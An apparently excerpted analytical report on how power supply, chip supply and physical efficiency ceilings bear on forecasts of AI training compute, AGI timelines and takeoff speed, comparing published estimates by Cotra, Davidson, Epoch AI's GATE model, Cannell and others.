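Developers have responded by planning their own power plants. The newsletter counts 70 GW of proposed generation at data-centre sites, of which only 5.6 GW is under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. It calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% extra capacity to keep the supply reliable when turbines stop or demand jumps.

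Because of these shortages, the agency's forecast for 2030 has barely changed since 2025, even though the largest technology companies planned to spend 75% more in 2026 than in 2025.

### Which limit binds this decade

The world is building more than enough generation for AI. Electricity use by AI-focused sites should grow by about 70 TWh a year until 2030. Solar output alone should grow by over 600 TWh a year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. The problem is getting power where and when it is needed. Infobae reports that over 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are waiting for grid connections. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support.

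Chips are also scarce. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, and new factories take years to build. Epoch AI ranks power as the tightest constraint and chips as the second, which probably still holds for a company that wants several gigawatts in one place. For the world as a whole, memory and advanced packaging seem at least as tight as power until 2028. In both cases, construction times and factory output are the limits that matter before 2030, and the physical limits on energy are thousands of times higher.

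Approaching those physical limits would require building much faster than we do now. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that solar output will rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, the same as in 2025. At that constant rate, reaching 9.8 PW would take more than 100,000 years. Using AI's 2 PW would also take about 800 billion Rubin GPUs, or about a hundred for every person alive.

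Electricity output would have to double between eleven and twelve times to grow 3,000-fold. *Cheap Power* calculates that if robots replaced human workers, an electricity industry built on today's solar technology would need 1.6 years to produce its own replacement. Growth at that limit would double output about every 13 months and reach 3,000-fold in about twelve and a half years. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates a similar pace, with robots doubling their own number in about a year. *Cheap Power* also estimates that the energy supply could double in about two weeks with thin panels that last only one year, but this design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale.

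## How do these estimates enter forecasts of AI timelines?

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability often start from training compute, the total number of operations that go into building a model:

training compute = spending on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × length of the run × utilisation

Better chips raise only the second factor. Over a few years, growth in spending can outweigh a slowdown in hardware progress. But spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, and once it levels off, long-run growth in computing power depends mostly on how much better chips can still get.

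### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Each dollar has therefore bought about 1.43 times as much compute every year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI gives for chips since 2023. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. A longer run occupies the chips for longer and costs more in proportion, so the 3.5-fold growth in cost already includes it. Separating the two leaves growth of 2.5-fold in the value of the chips at work:

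5 ≈ 2.5 (spending on chips) × 1.4 (run length) × 1.43 (hardware)

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 57% of the growth, hardware for 22% and longer runs for 21%. In a breakdown that counts chips instead of dollars, Epoch AI attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to the use of more chips. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which rose about 10% a year in the 22 models with data, because the trend was too weak.

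The table shows what would remain if some of these factors stopped growing.

| What keeps growing | Compute growth a year | Gain in four years | Years to a 625-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, run length and hardware | 5× | 625× | 4 |
| Spending and run length | 3.5× | 150× | 5.1 |
| Spending only | 2.5× | 39× | 7 |
| Hardware only | 1.43× | 4.2× | 18 |

If chips stopped improving tomorrow, the next 625-fold gain in training compute would arrive only about a year late. Training runs will probably stop getting longer before chips stop improving. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects runs to reach that length around 2027 on the current trend.

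A halt in spending would matter far more. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050. Even that assumes chips keep improving for two more decades, but if operations per dollar grew 49% a year, they would reach the limit set by electricity costs, about 2,200 times the H100's level, in the early 2040s.

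### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known forecast of this kind. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, based on several biological comparisons, or "anchors". The lowest was the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, and the highest was all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the resulting range spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when someone could afford the training run. Her median estimate was about 2050.

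For hardware, she assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off after a gain of about six orders of magnitude from 2020. That gain takes about twenty doublings, so at a steady pace the limit would arrive around 2070.

The ceilings for conventional chips allow much less improvement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, calculate that an H100 system provided 2.1 times as many operations per dollar as an A100 system, the leading choice in 2020. The electricity floor therefore limits operations per dollar to about 4,600 times the A100's level, or 3.7 orders of magnitude above it. At Cotra's rate of improvement, hardware would reach that limit in about 2050.

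Swapping one cap for the other would barely touch the early half of her forecast. In a scenario where transformative AI arrives in 2035, hardware has improved only 64-fold since 2020, which either cap allows. In a scenario where it arrives in 2070, the lower cap leaves about 200 times less compute for the same money. If algorithms improved by 30% a year, roughly the pace her model assumed, making up that shortfall would take about twenty years. (A gradual slowdown would shift some of this delay to earlier dates.)

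Cotra's assumed rate has held up well so far. It matches Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 32% a year since the early 2010s, and progress since 2023 has been faster. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also concludes that her forecasts of both spending and operations per dollar were close.

Cotra's large error was in software. The review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared her forecast with Epoch AI's data. Her assumptions implied that effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but in the data it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she assumed, which explains about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition, and wrote that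 she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Crox also put the newer numbers into a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extends Cotra's method to include AI that speeds up its own development. This moved the estimated date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work, from 2043 to 2030.

The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic, called the whole forecast a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That was a fair description of its later dates, but it applies much less to a forecast of 2030, because chips would still be far from any ceiling described above by then.

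### The argument that hardware rules out AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at no more than human cost, which they set at $25 an hour. They list ten conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Hardware is central to their argument, which reaches the opposite conclusion from most forecasters.

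The cost condition gets 16%, the lowest probability of the ten. The calculation starts from an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, whereas Cotra had used 10^15 to 10^16. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add three orders of magnitude because researchers needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one real one. They add two more because a neuron that fires once a second can compute about a hundred times a second whether to fire.

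They assume that an H100 does 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour, so matching the brain would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. That is 10,000 to 100,000 times more than $25 an hour, and they also want some margin for training and robots.

They expect chips to close only part of the gap. Growth of 27% a year for fifteen years gives a 38-fold gain, and they leave the last five years for building enough of the new hardware. They give a 98% chance of at least a tenfold gain and a 48% chance of at least a hundredfold gain. They know much less about how much computing an AGI would need, so they give equal probability to ten possibilities, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more.

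#### Does the arithmetic work?

The 16% follows from their tables only if a cost of exactly $25 an hour counts as a failure. Several combinations give exactly that cost. One of them, with a probability of 5%, is an AGI that needs 10^17 FLOP/s on chips ten times as cost-effective. If these cases count as successes, the total rises to about 25%.

The hardware forecast also has little influence on the result. If a thousandfold gain were certain, the probability of meeting the cost condition would rise only from 16% to 30%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI would probably still need too much computing. Even if the condition were certain to be met, the joint probability would be only 2.5%. Most of the pessimism comes from the other nine conditions, which include cheap robots, fast learning and the absence of war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is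 almost bound to give a low answer.

#### What has happened since

Their forecast for chips still looks reasonable. Operations per dollar have grown faster than the 27% a year they expected, but even 49% a year for fifteen years would give about a 400-fold gain, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. The long-run rate of 32% would give a 64-fold gain. They also put the chance that transistors become 100,000 times as energy-efficient within twenty years at well below 1%, which is consistent with Ho and colleagues' estimate that whole chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient.

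The estimate for the brain is much weaker. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 10^21 FLOP/s would mean 5 × 10^19 FLOP/J. This exceeds Davidson and colleagues' Landauer-based ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, and living tissue is very unlikely to be that efficient. The estimate is probably too high because it counts the operations needed to simulate a neuron as operations the neuron performs, a method that would make an ordinary logic gate look just as powerful.

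Current models also use far less computing than the estimates for the brain. Serving one user of DeepSeek R1 at 300 tokens a second, the speed in CoreWeave's test, takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, including the prompts. That is half a million times less than the lower estimate for the brain. R1 is not an AGI, and larger models need more. But Astral Codex Ten points out that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, which would be surprising if useful mental work required close to 10^20 FLOP/s.

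Software is improving quickly as well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought success would most plausibly require an AGI that uses 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing than a brain. If algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, that gain would take six to eight years. But the threefold rate is for training, and it measures the fall in compute needed to match what existing models can do, not how much the first AGI will need.

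Their costs are too low in one respect, because they assume the H100 runs at its full FP16 peak, which text generation rarely approaches. An hour of AI work could therefore cost ten times what they calculate for the same number of operations. That would be an error of one order of magnitude, while their estimate for the brain is uncertain by five or more. The later evidence therefore favours a much higher probability for the cost condition, but it leaves conditions such as cheap robots largely untested.

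### What recent models assume about compute

Most forecasts from 2025 and 2026 extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of comparing them with brains. Many use the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates this measure and adjusts it for changes in compute, staff and automation. With median settings, it predicts that AI will outperform a company's best programmers in December 2031. The group's previous model predicted January 2027. About one year of the delay comes from slower projected growth in compute and staff, and about another comes from counting the compute used for experiments, which the previous model left out.

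METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the same compute projection. In its model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and the annual rate then falls steadily to 1.25-fold by 2058. The median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is in the second half of 2032. That date is most sensitive to how fast software research meets diminishing returns and how readily better models lead to more automation. Compute growth is a fixed input, so the published sensitivity analysis doesn't seem to show how a hardware ceiling would change the date.

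The later part of this projection looks hard to reconcile with the ceilings. Compute would grow nearly a millionfold from 2030 to 2058. If operations per dollar keep rising 49% a year until 2030, they can then rise only about another 135-fold before reaching the electricity floor. Spending would have to grow several thousandfold to make up the difference, which would take an economy far larger than today's. This conflict affects only simulations with late dates. One of the AI Futures Model's developers gives a median of mid-2032 for full automation of coding but a 90th percentile of 2085, so a lower ceiling would make the late dates later but hardly move the median.

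Compute matters much more to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that progress in algorithms depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and not on how many researchers there are. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

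Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute growth halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

They apply the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because more of the progress towards that rate happens after the slowdown begins.

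These delays come from spending alone, since Whitfill and colleagues assume that operations per dollar keep improving at the past rate. Their rule also gives a rough estimate of how much delay a halt in hardware progress would add. With the growth rates in the table above, a doubling time of seven months would lengthen to nine months if hardware stopped improving while spending kept growing, and to about 32 months if spending stopped growing while hardware kept improving. If both stopped, time horizons would stop growing.

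That last result depends on leaving out researchers. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, most progress towards AGI comes from software, and automated researchers can keep improving that software. Whitfill and colleagues' evidence is inconclusive. Across 30 data points from two families of models, time horizons rose with training compute roughly in line with the rule, but the trend flattened somewhat at the top. The evidence also covers only the effect of more compute with algorithms held fixed, so it can't show whether better algorithms need more compute.

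Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives another reason to expect compute growth to slow before chips reach any ceiling. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the hardware. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, when the trend at the time implied it would arrive, to about 2035. The article doesn't convert this delay into a date for AGI.

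The slowdown was not yet visible in chip sales by late 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In *AI 2030*, Epoch AI expects exponential growth in compute, investment and hardware to continue until 2030.

| Forecast | What changes | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
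| Whitfill and colleagues, month-long tasks at 50% | OpenAI's projected spending replaces the past trend | 4 years later |
| Whitfill and colleagues, month-long tasks at 80% | The same | 7 years later |
| Epoch AI, trillion-dollar cluster | Longer lead times | About 5 years later |

None of these shifts isolates the effect of a limit on chip efficiency. The economic model *GATE* does include such a limit, taken from Ho and colleagues. According to the AI Futures Project, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with median settings, several years before chips would reach the central estimate of that limit at the recent pace of improvement.

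## Would hardware limits slow an AI takeoff?

Chip limits that hardly change the date of AGI could still change how fast AI improves around that date. Researchers call this period of rapid improvement a takeoff, but they measure it differently. The book *Superintelligence* defines it as the time from human-level AI to AI that far surpasses people. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses an earlier starting point. It measures the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the change and could make it within a year.

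### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

- **Software:** AI systems find better training methods, better data and better ways to use computing power while a model runs.
- **Chip technology:** AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.
- **Chip production:** AI systems and robots build more chips.

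Better software can run on every existing chip at once, but a better chip design helps only after factories have made the new chips. If chips four times as powerful make up a fifth of all those installed, total computing power is only 1.6 times what it would be if every chip were old. A fourfold software gain would have the same effect as quadrupling the number of chips.

Headroom limits how far each loop can go, and research returns partly determine how fast it gets there. Research returns are the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research doubles. According to Epoch AI, progress keeps accelerating if returns stay above one and slows if they are below one, even as investment grows.

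Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research doubles hardware efficiency about 5 times and software efficiency about 1.25 times. If the hardware estimate continued to hold, operations per dollar could rise 2,200-fold, from the H100's level to the limit set by electricity costs, with 4.7 times as much cumulative research. Recent research adds about 5% a year to the total, so this would take 73 years at a constant pace. It would take about seven years if research went ten times as fast, and about nine months if it went a hundred times as fast.

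Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs could make hardware research about a hundred times as fast without extra equipment. Even then, nine months would cover only the research, and returns would probably fall as chips approached the limit. New chips may also need new factories. Epoch AI cites a survey of 635 factory projects that took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region, but its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives four to five years.

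### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson tracks the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10^32. Takeoff would therefore cross a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOM), though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

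He expects investment to jump once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year, up to a cap of 1% of world GDP. Growth in cumulative research takes about eight years to rise from 5% a year to more than 10%, so operations per dollar double every three years at first, then faster. The model also includes a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips.

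With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about twelve years without AI automation and five years with it. When he varies the inputs, the median is about three years, and 80% of the results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

*GATE* credits Davidson with a method for estimating the upper limit on operations per dollar, which multiplies the maximum operations per joule by the maximum joules per dollar. A simpler version of his model, which leaves out AI automation, gives a rough idea of how much such a limit would matter. In that version, takeoff lasts about eight years. Using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run contributes one order of magnitude, better software about 1.1, and growth in chip spending about 0.8. The remaining 1.1 orders of magnitude must come from better chips, which requires a 13-fold gain in operations per dollar.

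The table repeats the calculation with less room for chips to improve during takeoff.

| Possible gain in operations per dollar | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 13-fold or more | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 8.5 years |
| 3-fold | 11 years |
| None | 13 years |

The effect of the electricity floor therefore depends on when takeoff begins. If operations per dollar keep growing 49% a year, they will still have room to grow about 135-fold in 2030, so the floor wouldn't slow a takeoff that began then. By 2040 they would have room to grow only 2.5-fold, and the floor would add about three years to a takeoff.

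Faster software progress makes hardware less important. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would grow 31% a year during takeoff, but Crox's later comparison found that it was tripling every year. At that rate, the simple takeoff would last four to five years, and a complete halt in chip progress would add about one more year. AI automation could change these results in either direction, because it would speed up software research but also bring chips to their limit sooner.

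### GATE

*GATE* connects the same processes to a model of the world economy. AI automates tasks, which raises output, and the economy invests part of that output in more chips and research. As chips improve, their progress slows:

growth in hardware efficiency = underlying growth × (log maximum − log current) ÷ (log maximum − log starting value)

Chips improve at the underlying rate multiplied by a fraction that starts at one and falls to zero at the ceiling. When they have covered half the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, they improve at half the underlying rate.

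By default, hardware starts at 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar of hardware and can reach a maximum of 10^23, with a range of 10^21 to 10^25. This default is generous because it compares a 4-bit ceiling with a 16-bit starting value and assumes electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and a ten-year chip life. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout and electricity at 10 cents, the same procedure gives a maximum of about 10^21, the bottom of the range.

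Epoch AI lists hardware research returns of 5.2, based on Davidson's estimate. The values in the *GATE* paper imply that doubling research spending supports about 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency. The second figure is lower because the paper assumes that research grows less than proportionally with spending.

Epoch AI names four parameters as the most important, and the hardware ceiling isn't one of them. The four are the compute needed for full automation, how early partial automation begins, the returns to hardware research, and the returns to software research. Epoch AI said it would publish a sensitivity analysis, but none seems to have appeared.

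The equation helps explain why. The table shows the gain in operations per dollar if research keeps the underlying growth rate at its initial 27.5% a year. The last column could also represent five years of research at five times the normal speed.

| Maximum (FLOP per year per dollar) | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 10× | 78× |
| 10^23 (default) | 12× | 180× |
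| 10^25 | 13× | 270× |
| No ceiling | 16× | 970× |

Lowering the default ceiling a hundredfold reduces the gain after ten years by less than a fifth, but the gain after 25 years by more than half. *GATE*'s default path to AGI takes only about a decade, which is too short for the ceiling to slow it much.

Producing more chips can make up for slower improvement, but rapid expansion is expensive in *GATE*. With the model's default settings, investing fast enough to double the world's computing stock in a year costs ten times as much as it would without bottlenecks. The model also caps computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, so that the heat from chips stays within 1% of what the Earth gives off. That cap is nearly a billion times the capacity of all AI hardware, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites.

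Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports that even with modest returns to research, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. When they add uncertainty among investors, incomplete rewards for research and workers who can't change tasks, the model still gives 12% growth at 40% automation. These tests vary the economic obstacles but keep the same limit on chips.

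The growth figures also depend on implausible amounts of investment. *GATE* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, and Potlogea and Ho themselves think its forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. Spending can make up for slow chip progress more easily in an economy that invests that much than in the real one.

Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, had the opposite worry. He thought the model effectively left out AI that is faster or better than human researchers. He also questioned how it handled falling software returns near a limit and the possibility of AI building chip factories faster. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median forecast.

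*GATE* also can't represent a takeoff driven by software alone, so its results can't be used to judge whether software could improve quickly while chips and the economy changed slowly. Potlogea and Ho explain that, in the model, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year.

### How far could takeoff go?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the headroom in each loop is about 12 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip technology if it approaches the Landauer limit, and 5 for chip production with energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add another 9.

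The table compares their totals with two lower estimates, all in OOM of effective compute. The first limits chip technology to the 2 OOM they give for conventional chips. The second keeps that limit and also uses *GATE*'s default of 4 OOM for software.

| Loops involved | Forethought's totals | Conventional chips only | Conventional chips, *GATE*'s software limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | 4 |
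| Software and chip technology | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| All three, energy on Earth | 23 | 19 | 11 |
| All three, all solar energy | 32 | 28 | 20 |

Effective compute recently grew about 10.7-fold a year in the data Crox used, so one order of magnitude is roughly a year of progress at that rate. Replacing the Landauer-based chip estimate with the conventional one therefore removes about four years of progress, and choosing the lower software limit removes about eight.

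The 12 OOM for software come from a comparison with human learning. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. They expected training GPT-6, which was still hypothetical when they wrote, to take 10^29 FLOP, assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in that training were as useful as one in the brain, matching human efficiency would reduce training compute by 5 OOM.

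They then add 4 to 10 OOM for learning more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives on focused academic study, and a machine could learn from better data. Evolution also had to build brains within biological constraints, so better learning algorithms may exist. The total is 9 to 15 OOM, with a midpoint of 12.

That range understates the uncertainty because it treats the first 5 OOM as fixed. A lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years. If the brain instead performs 10^20 FLOP/s, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower estimate, a lifetime of learning would take about 10^29 FLOP, and the first 5 OOM would disappear. Their estimate is probably much too high, but the software headroom depends directly on the brain's FLOP/s, which is disputed.

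*GATE* bases its lower figure partly on a guess about how long recent progress might last. Language and vision algorithms had improved by about 4 orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thought another 4 were more likely than not. In its documentation, Epoch AI allows for anything from 2 to 12 orders of magnitude.

### Cannell's argument from the brain

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that how fast a takeoff can be depends on how energy-efficient the brain is. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, chips could improve by the same factor after matching it, and AI-led research might compress those gains into a short time. If the brain is already close to the practical limit, chips would use up most of their remaining gains just to match it. AGI would then arrive near the end of hardware progress, with few hardware gains left to drive a fast takeoff.

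Cannell starts his estimate of the limit with wires. He assumes that carrying a bit reliably takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) per nanometre of wire, or roughly 100 fJ per millimetre, which is close to the figure for present chips. At that energy, signals along the brain's wiring would take about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerated more errors.

Cannell treats each synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a small analog multiplier. A result about as precise as an 8-bit number needs about 100,000 charged particles, because random noise would swamp a smaller signal. Across the whole brain, this adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. The two parts total 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, so his figures leave room for a 5- to 50-fold improvement. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

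Chips' room for improvement after they match the brain depends on which efficiency ceiling they can approach. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. The conventional ceiling at FP8 is about 24 times as high, while Davidson and colleagues' Landauer-based ceiling is 600,000 times as high. Cannell rejects the Landauer limit as a practical guide because real switches must be both fast and reliable. The Landauer-based figure also leaves out wires, so it seems more plausible that, as Cannell argues, chips will have fairly little headroom after reaching the brain's efficiency.

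Takeoff could still be fast, because energy per operation doesn't measure how much each operation contributes to solving a problem. Davidson and colleagues point out that people vary significantly in ability even though human brains all run on similar hardware. *Brain Efficiency* doesn't directly address how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks, so it doesn't rule out most of the software gains that Davidson and colleagues expect.

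More power can also make up for limited efficiency. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running about a thousand times as fast as a human brain would use around 10 kilowatts, which costs $1 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. No such machine exists, and ordinary GPUs would be far less efficient because they would have to fetch the network's connection weights from memory repeatedly. Cannell estimates that running one brain-sized network on GPUs at 100 steps a second would take 300 kilowatts for data movement alone, or $30 an hour. A gigawatt would still run more than 3,000 such networks, and more if several copies shared each read from memory.

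Extra power would increase the scale of a takeoff more than its speed, because new power plants and grid connections take years to build. Cannell's argument is therefore strongest against a takeoff that depends on rapid gains in chip efficiency. It is much weaker against a takeoff driven by software running in existing data centres.

### Would better chips arrive in time?

Davidson expects less than a year to pass between AGI and superintelligence. He reasons that AGI would make software research more than ten times as productive, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Few chips designed after AGI would reach data centres that quickly. Hardware progress would therefore affect such a short takeoff mainly through chips already in production, and a distant limit on hardware performance would have little effect.

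A takeoff lasting several years leaves time for new chips. At 49% growth a year, operations per dollar would rise 3.3-fold in three years and 54-fold in ten, even without help from AI. Better chips would add computing power directly. They could also speed up the software loop by giving researchers more computing power for software experiments, which Davidson treats as a possible bottleneck.

Whether hardware would slow a takeoff depends largely on the returns to software research. Davidson's figure of 1.25 is only slightly above one, and Epoch AI cites estimates between 0.5 and 3. If returns are well above one and experiments don't need much more computing power, software could approach its limit before a new generation of chips arrives. If returns are below one, AI research on software alone would slow down, and continued fast progress would need better chips or more of them. Factory lead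 times would then determine much of the speed of progress. The chip ceiling would matter most in a takeoff that started late or lasted more than a decade.

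## Why do published estimates disagree?

A forecaster's estimate of how much a limit on chip efficiency would slow AI progress depends on which published limit they use. The table compares the main published limits.

| Source | Type of figure | Baseline | Precision | Technology allowed | Level | Stated room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022 | Forecast of a plateau | GPUs of 2006–2021 | FP32 | Smaller transistors, more cores | One GPU | Speed levels off at 10^14–10^15 FLOP/s |
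| Department of Energy, 2022 | Target for two decades | No particular chip | None given | Any, including software | Microelectronics generally | 1,000× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Upper bound | H100 | FP4, converted to FP16 | Conventional digital CMOS | Arithmetic units and their wires | 207× |
| Dally, 2024 | Forecast without a date | NVIDIA chips of 2024 | Free to change | Sparsity, number formats, data movement | Chip | 10× |
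| Davidson and colleagues, 2025 | Upper bound | About 10^13 FLOP/J | 8 bits for the ceiling, none given for the baseline | Any irreversible computer | Bit erasures only | 6.5 OOM |
| Mamaluy and colleagues, 2026 | Target | 10–100 pJ per operation | None given | Analog and other non-digital circuits | Whole system, with cooling | 100–10,000× |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu give their plateau as a speed, so converting it to FLOP/J would require guessing the chip's power consumption. The other five estimates can be put on a common scale.

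### One baseline and one precision

Rubin at FP8 is a convenient baseline because Davidson and colleagues' ceiling already assumes 8-bit numbers. It does 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J, or one operation per 103 fJ. The table below measures Dally's tenfold gain from the B200, the newest chip in his talk, and the Department of Energy's target from the H100, which came out in the year the programme began. It divides Ho and colleagues' FP4 ceiling by four to convert it to FP8, following their square rule.

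| Source | Stated room | Efficiency at FP8 (FLOP/J) | Headroom over Rubin at FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dally | 10× | 4.5 × 10^13 | 4.6× |
| Mamaluy and colleagues | 100–10,000× | 10^13 to 10^15 | 1–100× |
| Ho and colleagues | 207× | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120× |
| Department of Energy | 1,000× | 2.8 × 10^15 | 290× |
| Davidson and colleagues | 3,000,000× | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000× |

Using a common baseline changes several of the estimates, but their range is as wide as before. The two corrections to Ho and colleagues' estimate partly cancel. Moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles the headroom to 415-fold, and moving from the H100 to Rubin then divides it by 3.4.

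Mamaluy and colleagues' target shrinks a hundredfold when measured from Rubin's peak, because their baseline of 10 to 100 pJ describes much less efficient computing. A thousandfold improvement on 100 pJ would be 100 fJ, so by that measure Rubin is already close to the Department of Energy's twenty-year goal. This comparison favours Rubin, because Mamaluy and colleagues' figures include the losses of a whole data centre.

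Dally's estimate is the hardest to restate at a fixed numerical precision, because he expects some of the tenfold gain to come from better number formats. If those formats accounted for a factor of two, the remaining headroom at FP8 would be only 2.3-fold.

### Where the gaps come from

The conventional ceiling is 26 times as high as Dally's forecast, almost entirely because the two have different time horizons. The limit implied by the industry roadmap's projections for 2037, about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/J at FP8, is only 1.3 times Dally's figure.

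The gap between the conventional ceiling and the Landauer-based one is about 25,000-fold. It splits into three parts:

| Change in assumptions | Factor |
|---|---|
| Leave out wires, and use midpoints instead of a simulation | 4 |
| Cut the energy per event from 0.17 aJ to the Landauer limit | 52 |
| Cut the events per operation from 1,200 to 10 | 120 |

The factor of 52 is the reliability margin. The factor of 120 depends on which technology is allowed, because a circuit must be partly reversible to erase only ten bits.

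Neither ceiling includes main memory. If memory uses 5 pJ per bit, replacing the conventional ceiling with the Landauer-based one would raise the headroom for large training products only from 19-fold to 22-fold, and would barely change it for generating text. Most of the disagreement about arithmetic therefore matters little if memory does not improve.

### Forecasts, targets and bounds

Most of these figures could be right at the same time because they describe different things. Dally predicts what engineers will achieve with known methods, while the Department of Energy sets a target. Ho and colleagues estimate the upper limit for conventional chips, and Davidson and colleagues estimate the limit for any computer that erases information. Davidson and colleagues also accept the 200-fold estimate for current technology, so their own estimate doesn't contradict it.

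A forecast or target conflicts with a bound only if it exceeds the bound. The Department of Energy's target is 2.4 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate, but it includes gains from software and lies within that estimate's range of uncertainty.

Mamaluy and colleagues disagree with Ho and colleagues about digital circuits. Mamaluy and colleagues' lowest figure for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate works out to 50 fJ per FLOP. Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling corresponds to about a sixtieth of that energy, assuming that wires improve along with switches.

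### What remains in dispute

The next table varies one quantity at a time across Ho and colleagues' range and keeps the others at their midpoints. The number of wires changes with the number of switches.

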